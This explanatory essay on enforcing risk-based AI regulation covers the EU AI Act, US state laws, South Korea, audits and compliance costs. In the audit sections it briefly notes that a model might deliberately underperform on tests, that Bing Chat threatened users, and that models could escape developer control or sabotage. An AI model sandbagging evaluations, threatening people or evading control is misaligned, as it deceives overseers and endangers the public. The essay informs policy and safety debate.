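# Can risk-based regulation of AI be enforced through binding rules on audits, transparency and lifecycle obligations?

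## What risk-based regulation of AI is and which laws use it

Risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) imposes more duties on an AI system, and on the companies that build and use it, the more harm the system could do. A spam filter carries almost no duties, while software that ranks job applicants may need testing, documentation and a human supervisor. A few uses are illegal. The European Union built its AI Act of 2024 on this approach, and New York City, several American states and South Korea have passed narrower laws that use parts of it. Much of this law does not apply yet. As of December 2026, the EU's main duties for high-risk systems are still a year away, and Colorado has repealed its 2024 statute before any company had to comply with it.

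### Risk and scarce attention

Article 3 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A shopping site's recommendation software makes mistakes constantly, but they do very little harm. Software that helps run a power grid can carry more risk even if it fails only once in many years, because that failure could put lives in danger.

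Laws scale duties to risk mostly because regulators have few people. Suppose an authority can examine fifty systems a year in a market of ten thousand. If it picks at random, an average system waits two hundred years. If it examines only the five hundred systems that the law identifies as most likely to do serious harm, the wait falls to ten years. Companies can benefit too, because makers of harmless products avoid the cost of technical files and audits. While the AI Act was a draft, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Pyramid of risks* (2021) described a plan to regulate AI "only as strictly necessary to address specific levels of risk".

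A risk tier is a legal class of AI systems or models with its own set of duties. The legislature decides in advance which uses or models belong in each tier; nobody calculates a risk figure for each product. One reason is that some harms are hard to quantify. *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept* notes that the word "risk" implies a quantity, yet the AI Act also applies it to fundamental rights, which require a qualitative judgement. A wrongful refusal of asylum and a crushed hand, for example, cannot be measured in the same unit. Lawmakers therefore compare such harms politically, and companies and critics still dispute the boundaries between tiers.

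### Rules before release, and promises

A legal system can also deal with dangerous products after they cause harm. Under liability law, a company can sell what it likes, but people injured by the product can sue for compensation, and the prospect of paying gives the company a motive to take care. *Ex ante* rules instead require the company to show that it has taken care before it releases the product. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* describes rules of this kind, which require providers to anticipate foreseeable misuse and take measures that reflect the state of the art.

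*Ex ante* rules make most sense where liability works badly. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software rejected them, and the European Commission notes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. A disaster could also cost more than any company could pay. But *ex ante* rules burden products that would never have hurt anyone, and risk tiers are the usual way to limit that waste.

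The United States also has a prominent example of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026). Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. As written, this resembles what Illinois will soon require by statute, and it comes a year earlier. But a company that misses the December deadline breaks no law, because the commitments are voluntary.

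Some instruments, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, are voluntary ways to demonstrate compliance with binding duties. A company may follow the code or, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, demonstrate compliance by "alternative adequate means".

### Tiers by use and tiers by capability

Most risk tiers depend on a system's purpose. The same text-analysis software might be unregulated when it sorts a shop's customer reviews and heavily regulated when it sorts job applications. This approach works fairly well for products with one purpose but poorly for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into many products. No one can judge the dangers of such a model from any single use.

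Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, explain the alternative of regulating models by their capabilities. A developer's training choices determine whether a model can, for example, produce sexual images of children, and this carries over to every product built on the model. Legislators have no simple way to measure capability, so they mostly use the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps). California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and call models above it frontier models.

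Tiers of this kind remain rare in binding law. Schwab and colleagues coded the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Prohibitions covered uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as their capabilities. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions had a binding rule requiring developers to evaluate their models.

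### What companies owe, and what enforcement takes

These laws impose three kinds of duties. Evidence and audit duties require a developer to hold test results and documents before release, or to pay for a third-party audit, in which someone independent of both developer and user examines the system or the company against stated criteria. Disclosure duties require a company to give information to the public, its customers or the state, such as how it judges severe risks. Lifecycle obligations continue after release and include keeping logs, monitoring performance, reporting serious incidents and reassessing a system after a substantial modification. EU law defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change that affects compliance, or a change in the system's intended purpose.

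To enforce these rules, an authority has to detect a breach, prove it, impose a sanction and get the fault corrected, and a law may equip it well for some of these steps and poorly for others. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law, covers all four steps in one procedure. For the AI systems it supervises directly, the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, can inspect premises and order a company to open its systems and preserve its documents. It must send the company its preliminary findings before it decides. It can then fine the company, order it to correct the fault, and add penalties for each day of delay. The office can also accept commitments from the company instead of finding a breach, make them binding, and reopen the case if the company breaks them.

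### The EU AI Act

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha calls the AI Act "product safety legislation at heart", and its structure resembles the EU's rules for toys or lifts more than a charter of rights. The Act applies to providers, who develop a system or model and put it on the market, and to deployers, who use a system in their own work. The amended text, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), covers any provider that sells into the EU, including those based outside the EU.

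There are four tiers. The top tier bans nine practices, including social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The second covers high-risk systems, which are either used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring, exam marking, policing and border control, or are safety parts of products that EU law already regulates. Their providers must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, activity logs, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They must also complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing before sale that the system meets the law. The third tier carries only transparency duties, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. The fourth covers all other systems, which the Commission describes as the vast majority of those in use, and has no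 duties of its own.

General-purpose models fall outside these risk tiers. Since August 2025, their providers have had to document their models, summarise their training data and adopt a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

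The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of most other duties, it is €15 million or 3 percent. The European Commission's text of Article 101 sets that same maximum for providers of general-purpose models. The AI Office has been able to use its powers over those models since 2 August 2026. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission plans formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

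### The Digital Omnibus and the postponed duties

The high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. Five weeks before the first date, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards, official guidance and the national authorities that member states had to set up were all late. The Act describes its requirements in broad terms, such as a high level of robustness, and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one of these standards is presumed to comply. According to the regulation's recitals, keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification.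 The law firm Cooley also treats the missing standards as the main cause.

Politics also played a part. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, presented the law as a step towards competitiveness and less paperwork, in an announcement that the EU's diplomatic service carried as *Artificial Intelligence*. But the Omnibus kept the four tiers and added the ninth banned practice, which covers systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban takes effect on 2 December 2026. Legislators also rejected the Commission's proposal to end the registration of systems that providers judge to be outside the high-risk tier, though they simplified the procedure. The AI Office gained sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines,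 as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new units of the same type and model. Under the new dates, a company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

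### New York City and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, is the oldest and narrowest of these laws. It covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions. Before they use such a tool, an independent auditor must have audited it for bias within the past year. The audit compares how the tool treats candidates of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Employers and agencies must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates ten business days' notice. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation.

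Colorado went much further with its 2024 Act, the closest US equivalent to the EU's high-risk tier. The Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take care to prevent discrimination in fields such as employment, housing, lending and health care. The legislature delayed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block the law, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the 2024 Act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

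Colorado's new statute applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" about consumers. It keeps transparency and documentation duties and gives consumers certain rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It drops the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports, along with the impact assessments. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, and cites the EU's delay and the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws as other signs of that concern. The old Act carried penalties of up to $20,000 per violation under the state's consumer protection statute, which the new law is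 also part of.

### The three state frontier laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate AI models according to the computation used to train them, and their laws follow one template, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* describes. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws target catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable chance that a model materially contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, for instance, or by escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit such risks. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model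 before they deploy it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. None of the three laws requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

California's SB 53 came first and has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers to report an incident within fifteen days, protects employees who raise concerns, and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

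New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 in a weaker form than the legislature passed in June 2025. The earlier version would have barred companies from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that it would be amended, and the March 2026 amendments removed the bar. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* reports that the changes brought the act close to California's law and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act still sets a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, at 72 hours, and requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them before they operate a frontier model in the state.

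Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, has the same penalties and 72-hour limit as New York's law. It is the only one of the three state laws that requires audits. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party. The law also sets rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing the report. The framework duty starts on the same day, and the ownership and whistleblower provisions start a year earlier. All three states would let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead, but Illinois will accept one only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as its own.

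### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, sets tiers by both how a system is used and how much computation went into training it. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending must manage risks, arrange human oversight and tell users about the system. Providers of generative AI must label its output. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life. Fines are at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), far below European levels, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any.

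| Law | Covers | Main duties apply from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: banned practices | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025; ninth ban 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 (listed uses); 2 August 2028 (regulated products) | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Model providers | 2 August 2025; AI Office powers from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
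| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | July 2023 | $1,500 per violation |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of decision tools | 1 January 2027 | Under consumer protection statute |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
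| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | High-impact, generative and very large AI | 22 January 2026 | 30 million won |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Companies that sign | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | None |

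## The case for requiring evidence before release and outside audits

Supporters of mandatory audits want to put the burden of proof on developers, so that a model is held back when the evidence about its safety is inconclusive. Suppose testers spend a month attacking the safeguards that should stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen, and they still cannot tell whether a determined attacker would get through. Under the three state frontier laws, which require no regulator's approval, the company could release the model anyway. Supporters would make the company wait until it had convincing evidence of safety and someone independent had checked that evidence.

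Supporters of these requirements argue that developers know more about their systems than anyone else does, and that much of the harm falls on other people. They add that some of this harm is permanent, so a lawsuit afterwards comes too late, and that qualified outsiders can check a developer's claims if they get access. They conclude that developers should produce the evidence, and do so before release. Each premise is partly true and holds better for some AI systems than for others.

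### What developers know

A frontier developer knows how it trained a model, which tests it ran and which results it left out of the published report, while outsiders mostly see the finished product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. It also found that the documents companies published with their models often left out how outsiders had tested the models.

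California's law relies on disclosure, which Brundage and colleagues think is not enough on its own. Some important details should stay secret, because a full account of a safeguard would help people break it, and much of what companies publish takes an expert to interpret. They also expect disclosure to become less adequate. Companies may keep their most dangerous models for internal use, where the public cannot test them, and a capable model might deliberately do badly on a test, so even an honest company would publish a misleading score.

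Companies also have a motive not to write down what they know. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote standard legal advice that an engineer's email about a possible defect can later help the other side in court. They also cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, a search assistant that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on their causes. A legal duty to keep records weakens the motive to stay silent, because failing to keep a record would itself break the law.

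But a developer can know more about its system than anyone else and still know very little. The lawyer Andrew Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, describes how IBM's engineers could only guess why Watson, their quiz-playing computer, had answered "Toronto" to a question about American cities. If nobody understands why a system fails, the law has to make the developer run experiments to find out, because disclosing what it already knows is not enough. The case for requiring evidence before release therefore depends on whether tests can show that a system is safe enough.

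The argument is also weaker for high-risk uses than for frontier models. An employer knows who applied for a job and whom the hiring software rejected, while the software's developer may know neither. New York City makes employers and employment agencies responsible for audits of such software.

### Who bears the harm

AI can harm people who had no say in its use, such as job applicants screened by software, or a hospital that suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack but may never have bought anything from the model's developer. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for licensing frontier models, treats this as a market failure because a few companies get the rewards while the risks spread across whole populations. Companies also face an internal conflict of interest, since the people who decide whether precautions are sufficient work for a business that wants to launch. *Certified Safe* cites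 a *Washington Post* story that OpenAI pressed its safety team to rush tests to meet a launch date.

An AI company that delays a model to make it safer risks falling behind its competitors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a substantial sacrifice in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

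The six-week delay is evidence for both sides, because it shows that waiting is a real burden and that a company will sometimes accept it without any legal duty. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, attributes such behaviour to a "Race to the Top", in which recruits and customers favour careful companies and rivals copy them. Drug makers respond to similar pressure. *Certified Safe* notes that almost all American drug recalls are voluntary, because selling a dangerous drug ruins a company's reputation and finances.

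Reputation, however, only deters harms that people notice and can trace to a company. A bank whose credit model is slightly unfair to one group may have no reason to complain to the developer. Even if most companies behave well, one careless company could cause a disaster, which is an argument Amodei makes against relying on self-regulation. The need for binding rules depends on how much care companies take without them, and the voluntary White House Accord will provide some evidence of this after its December 2026 deadline for hiring outside auditors.

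### Harm that courts reach too late

Algorithms may do slow damage that nobody traces to them, or work well for years and then fail disastrously. Tutt expects lawsuits and market pressure to respond too slowly to either kind of harm. Tutt concedes that American liability law coped reasonably well with the car, but crashes are frequent and visible, and the injured usually know who hit them, so courts had a steady supply of cases to learn from.

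A good safety record is also weak evidence about rare failures. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. A vehicle that fails on one flight in ten still has almost a 40 percent chance of completing nine flights in a row.

A trained model is, in effect, a file of numbers called weights. A thief who copies the file has everything the developer paid hundreds of millions of dollars to create, and no court can recall the copy. The scheme in *Certified Safe* therefore requires a developer to get permission, and to show that its security is adequate, before it trains a large model.

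Most regulated AI does not cause irreversible harm. A bank, for example, can reverse a wrongful loan refusal and compensate the applicant, provided that the applicant finds out. For credit and hiring tools, the argument for evidence before release therefore depends on how hard the harm is to detect, and good records or a right to an explanation might deal with part of that problem. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model would be irreversible, but nobody has yet seen one and people disagree about how likely one is. Irreversibility justifies a heavy burden of proof only if the law can tell these two groups of systems apart.

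### What outside checks have found

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models before release and, according to Brundage and colleagues, found safety problems that the developers fixed before launch. This is the most direct evidence that outside testing helps. In another early example of outside review, the evaluation group METR assessed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

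In these cases the developers took part voluntarily, and developers can usually influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator publishes. An examiner can also show that a fault exists more easily than that none do, since a clean report may only mean that the examiner looked in the wrong place. A rule that shifts the burden of proof relies heavily on clean reports, because developers need them to release a product.

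Financial auditors routinely read confidential accounts, so secrecy is no reason to keep auditors out of AI companies. But Enron and Wirecard committed fraud despite being audited, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. Drawing on this history, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine a whole company, including the models it uses only internally, with access to training records, model internals and staff. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the system changed enough to undermine them. They also grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

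Private organisations would do this work under public supervision, as in financial auditing. The paper argues for this because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and because no single institution should hold all the power over AI oversight. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier companies to assess, a government team could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. The small number of companies is a serious problem for the private model. Brundage and colleagues blame audit failures such as Enron partly on auditors who earned most of their income from a few large clients, and frontier AI auditors would be in the same position.

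### The drug-approval model

Drug regulation is the best-known system that puts the burden of proof on the producer. Tutt used it as the model for a federal agency that would approve dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell them. Later proposals for an "FDA for AI", named after the US Food and Drug Administration, follow the same idea.

Two disasters gave the FDA its powers. In 1937 a company in Tennessee dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous antifreeze, without testing the mixture for toxicity. The medicine killed over a hundred people, many of them children, and a year later Congress required companies to submit safety evidence before sale. In 1960 a manufacturer applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in use abroad. The FDA held up the application for a year because the animal results did not match the company's claims, and during that time doctors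 discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. Congress responded in 1962 with strict rules on clinical trials.

The 1937 poisoning and thalidomide offer different lessons, though supporters of approval tell them as one story. A simple toxicity test would have caught the 1937 poison. Thalidomide passed the limited tests its makers ran. The delay in US approval protected most Americans, and the decisive evidence came from countries where people were already taking the drug.

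To get a new drug approved, a company tests the compound in the laboratory, runs several phases of trials on thousands of patients, and submits the results to FDA experts, who take six to ten months to decide. Tutt's equivalent for a self-driving car is a study showing that the software is as safe per mile as a typical vehicle was in 2012. A regulator could approve the software for highways only, and punish anyone who sold it for other roads.

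Driving suits this approach because it is one task with a known accident rate. *Certified Safe* addresses the harder case of frontier models, borrowing mainly from how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and plan an experiment for each. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would verify the results. A model that passed would get a licence stating how the company may deploy it and which safety measures must continue. The regulator could later order a recall.

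This is easier than it sounds because few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so the regulator would have few applications, and those companies all build models in roughly the same stages. The report also cites aviation's record. When the report was published, only two people had died on American commercial flights since 2010. That figure leaves out the 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which involved an aircraft that the FAA had certified.

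The hardest part is making the list complete. *Certified Safe*, citing work by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell on an "FDA for AI", warns that nobody yet knows how to do this because the risks of AI are so new. A drug can be tested on the particular disease it treats, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Unlike a drug, it also faces attackers who keep inventing new methods.

Enforcement is also harder for AI than for drugs. A drug company earns nothing from a drug it cannot sell, but an AI company could secretly profit from an unlicensed model by using it in its own research. A rule that required approval only before sale would not cover this use.

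### Whether to wait for evidence of harm

Many opponents of early regulation accept that developers should bear some burden of proof, but think legislators must meet one first. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024, he said rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues reply that such a high standard can keep the required evidence from being produced. Developers hold much of the evidence about their systems, and they employ or fund many of the researchers who might study the rest. Without a legal duty to share evidence, they share what suits them, and the resulting shortage becomes the reason not to create that duty.

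Their solution is to separate substantive rules, which limit what a company may do, from process rules, which limit how it does it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban but is a reason to introduce a reporting duty sooner. They propose fifteen process measures, including registration of models, internal and independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required independent risk assessments.

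The authors compare today's calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s. The comparison is unfair in one respect. By 1964, a committee advising the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the industry was denying existing evidence, whereas much of the evidence on catastrophic AI risk is missing. But this difference also supports the authors' case, because scientists could count smokers and deaths without the tobacco companies' permission, while nobody can study an unreleased AI model unless its developer allows it.

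The two camps are closer than they appear. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote one of the calls for evidence that Casper and colleagues criticise, but they reserved their high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy and supported a registry, evaluations and incident reporting. Casper and Bommasani both later contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, although contributors did not have to endorse all of its claims.

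The argument is strong for reporting duties but much weaker for approval requirements. A mandatory audit starts as a rule about process, but it becomes a limit on what the company may do if failing it stops a release. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can count against such limits. They also call the downside of registration "practically negligible" without measuring it, though compliance costs are one of the main objections to binding rules.

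### What the companies now propose

Anthropic once supported transparency rules alone. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that it made this choice because regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew quite what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have produced pointless paperwork.

The company has since changed its mind, and in June 2026 it asked Congress to require independent safety tests. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for the government to have the power to stop or discourage companies from releasing models that carry a serious risk of catastrophe. According to Quartz (2026), the plan would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. The computing threshold is the same as the EU's and lower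 than the American one.

In November Amodei went further, with a plan that Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. The government could stop not only a release but also a training run or internal use, which approval at the point of sale would not cover. It would have to follow a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary decisions.

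The remaining two principles concern speed. A model much stronger than its predecessors could not help build the next generation until a waiting period had passed, and the law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Amodei suggests the waiting period as one possible way to keep AI from improving itself without human involvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment.

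A waiting period applies even to a model that passes every test, so it does not require the developer to prove anything. The reason for having one is closer to the reason delay helped in the thalidomide case, where a hidden fault had time to appear. But patients abroad were taking thalidomide during that time. If only a few testers use a model during the waiting period, the delay will reveal much less.

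Anthropic has an interest in the proposal because it currently bears the cost of its own delays alone, and a law would impose similar costs on its rivals. That does not make the proposal wrong, and OpenAI has also supported regulation. Its head, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in 2023 that the company supported licensing with risk assessments before release, and in September 2026 it backed California's audit bills and mandatory national rules. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 have promised legislation, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto it.

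An approval law must also specify what happens if examiners do not finish in time. In 1938 Congress gave the FDA 60 days to reject a drug, and in 1962 it extended the limit to 180. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed US framework on this point. CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release, but it could not block them, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Under such a rule, delays at an understaffed agency would shift the burden of proof back to the public. Without a deadline, the same agency could keep a safe and useful model off the market for years.

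## The case that binding rules are too rigid

Opponents of detailed AI law worry that it will delay safe and useful products by years or keep them from being built at all. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody sues over a product that never existed. The critics include software companies, trade associations, think tanks and officials. Few of them oppose all AI law, and many accept that some AI is dangerous. They object that fixed duties go out of date, burden small companies most, multiply across borders and reward paperwork over safety.

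### Laws that go out of date

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft classified AI by purpose and had no chapter on general-purpose models, so legislators added one during negotiations. The duties for hiring software will start more than six years after the proposal. Many American bills treat AI as a static, uniform technology, according to an article in Lawfare, and their definitions may not fit future models.

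The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with mandated transparency because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. A company can rewrite its safety framework whenever it learns something, but a legislature that has prescribed a particular test must amend the law once the test stops being useful.

Defenders of binding rules answer that a statute can state goals and leave the details to documents that are easier to change. The AI Act does this with harmonised standards, and it lets the Commission adjust the computing threshold for systemic risk without a new statute. But general goals also draw complaints. New York's frontier bill originally required safeguards against unreasonable risks, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected in *An Examination of California and New York Policy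 on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) that the bill gave no criteria for an appropriate safeguard. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Digital Omnibus, reports that in many cases people wanted clarity about the existing rules more than they wanted different ones.

A rule precise enough to follow without a lawyer will probably become outdated, but making it general enough to last leaves companies unsure what it requires. EU companies face that uncertainty now because the standards are late.

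Legislators can also add a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless they renew it. The JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, warns that legislators may promise a faithful review to win over opponents and then make the law permanent anyway. A vague clause also leaves companies unsure which rules will survive. The EU changed the AI Act without a sunset clause. The Commission proposed the amending law, the Omnibus, in November 2025, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026 (HaystackID, 2026). Seven months is quick for EU legislation, although most of the urgency came from a deadline the EU had set itself.

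### What compliance costs

Much of the cost of complying with these laws is fixed. A provider of a high-risk system needs a quality management system, which means written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products, whether it sells ten copies or ten thousand.

The best-known estimates of compliance costs come from a 2021 study for the Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues at the Centre for European Policy Studies and two consultancies. The law was still a draft, so they listed the tasks it would create and estimated the labour each would take, rather than observing companies that were complying. For a system that cost €170,000 to develop, they estimated that compliance would cost about €29,000, or 17 percent of that. A company without a quality management system would need another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

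Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, part of the American think tank ITIF, used these figures to estimate that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) describes the dispute that followed. Mueller had included the cost of quality management systems. Commission staff had left it out and called including it "misleading", because most companies that make AI already had such systems.

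The two sides also disagreed about what share of AI would count as high-risk, which Mueller said the debate depended on. The research team replied that the 17 percent figure applied only to high-risk systems, and only at companies that weren't already doing any of the required work. If a tenth of AI spending goes to high-risk systems, an extra 17 percent on those systems adds 1.7 percent to total spending.

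The larger number was still in use after the argument about it. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* has it in the headline and cites the Commission's 2021 study in its reference list. The article also cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association, which puts annual operating costs at €300,000 and mentions more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. An annual cost of €300,000 would be 10% of revenue for a company with revenue of €3 million, and 0.01% for one with revenue of €3 billion.

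Newer research describes the burden without measuring it. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 semi-structured interviews and a workshop. The German AI Association supported the work and, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *How the AI Act can be simplified without losing its protective effect*, opened its network to the researchers. Fifteen interviews can show where the Act overlaps with existing rules on finance, health or manufacturing, but not what an average company will pay. Members of a trade association also have a reason to stress the cost.

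The European Commission made its own case for simplification in its *Digital Package*. It expected its changes to data, cybersecurity and AI law to together save businesses a one-off total of up to €5 billion by 2029. It also extended the AI Act's concessions for small firms, such as simpler technical documentation, to another 8,250 companies. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the estimates simplistic and one-sided, and warns that other effects could outweigh the savings. For example, if weaker safeguards let more faulty systems through, the estimate would not count the resulting harm to people.

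All these figures are forecasts or companies' own accounts. Nobody can measure what the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems cost until companies have to comply with them.

### What happened under the GDPR

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. The law drove out about a third of the available apps, and the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. Janssen and colleagues estimated that, in the long run, consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps, using a model of the app market that assigns no value to privacy.

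In a 2018 working paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in the EU and the United States before and after the law. They found that weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent relative to the United States, and the average deal shrank by 39.6 percent. The comparison overstates the worldwide loss if some of the money moved to American start-ups, because each such move lowers EU investment and also raises the American investment it is measured against.

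A third study, by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, examined the advantage to large companies by tracking the outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained market share. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising.

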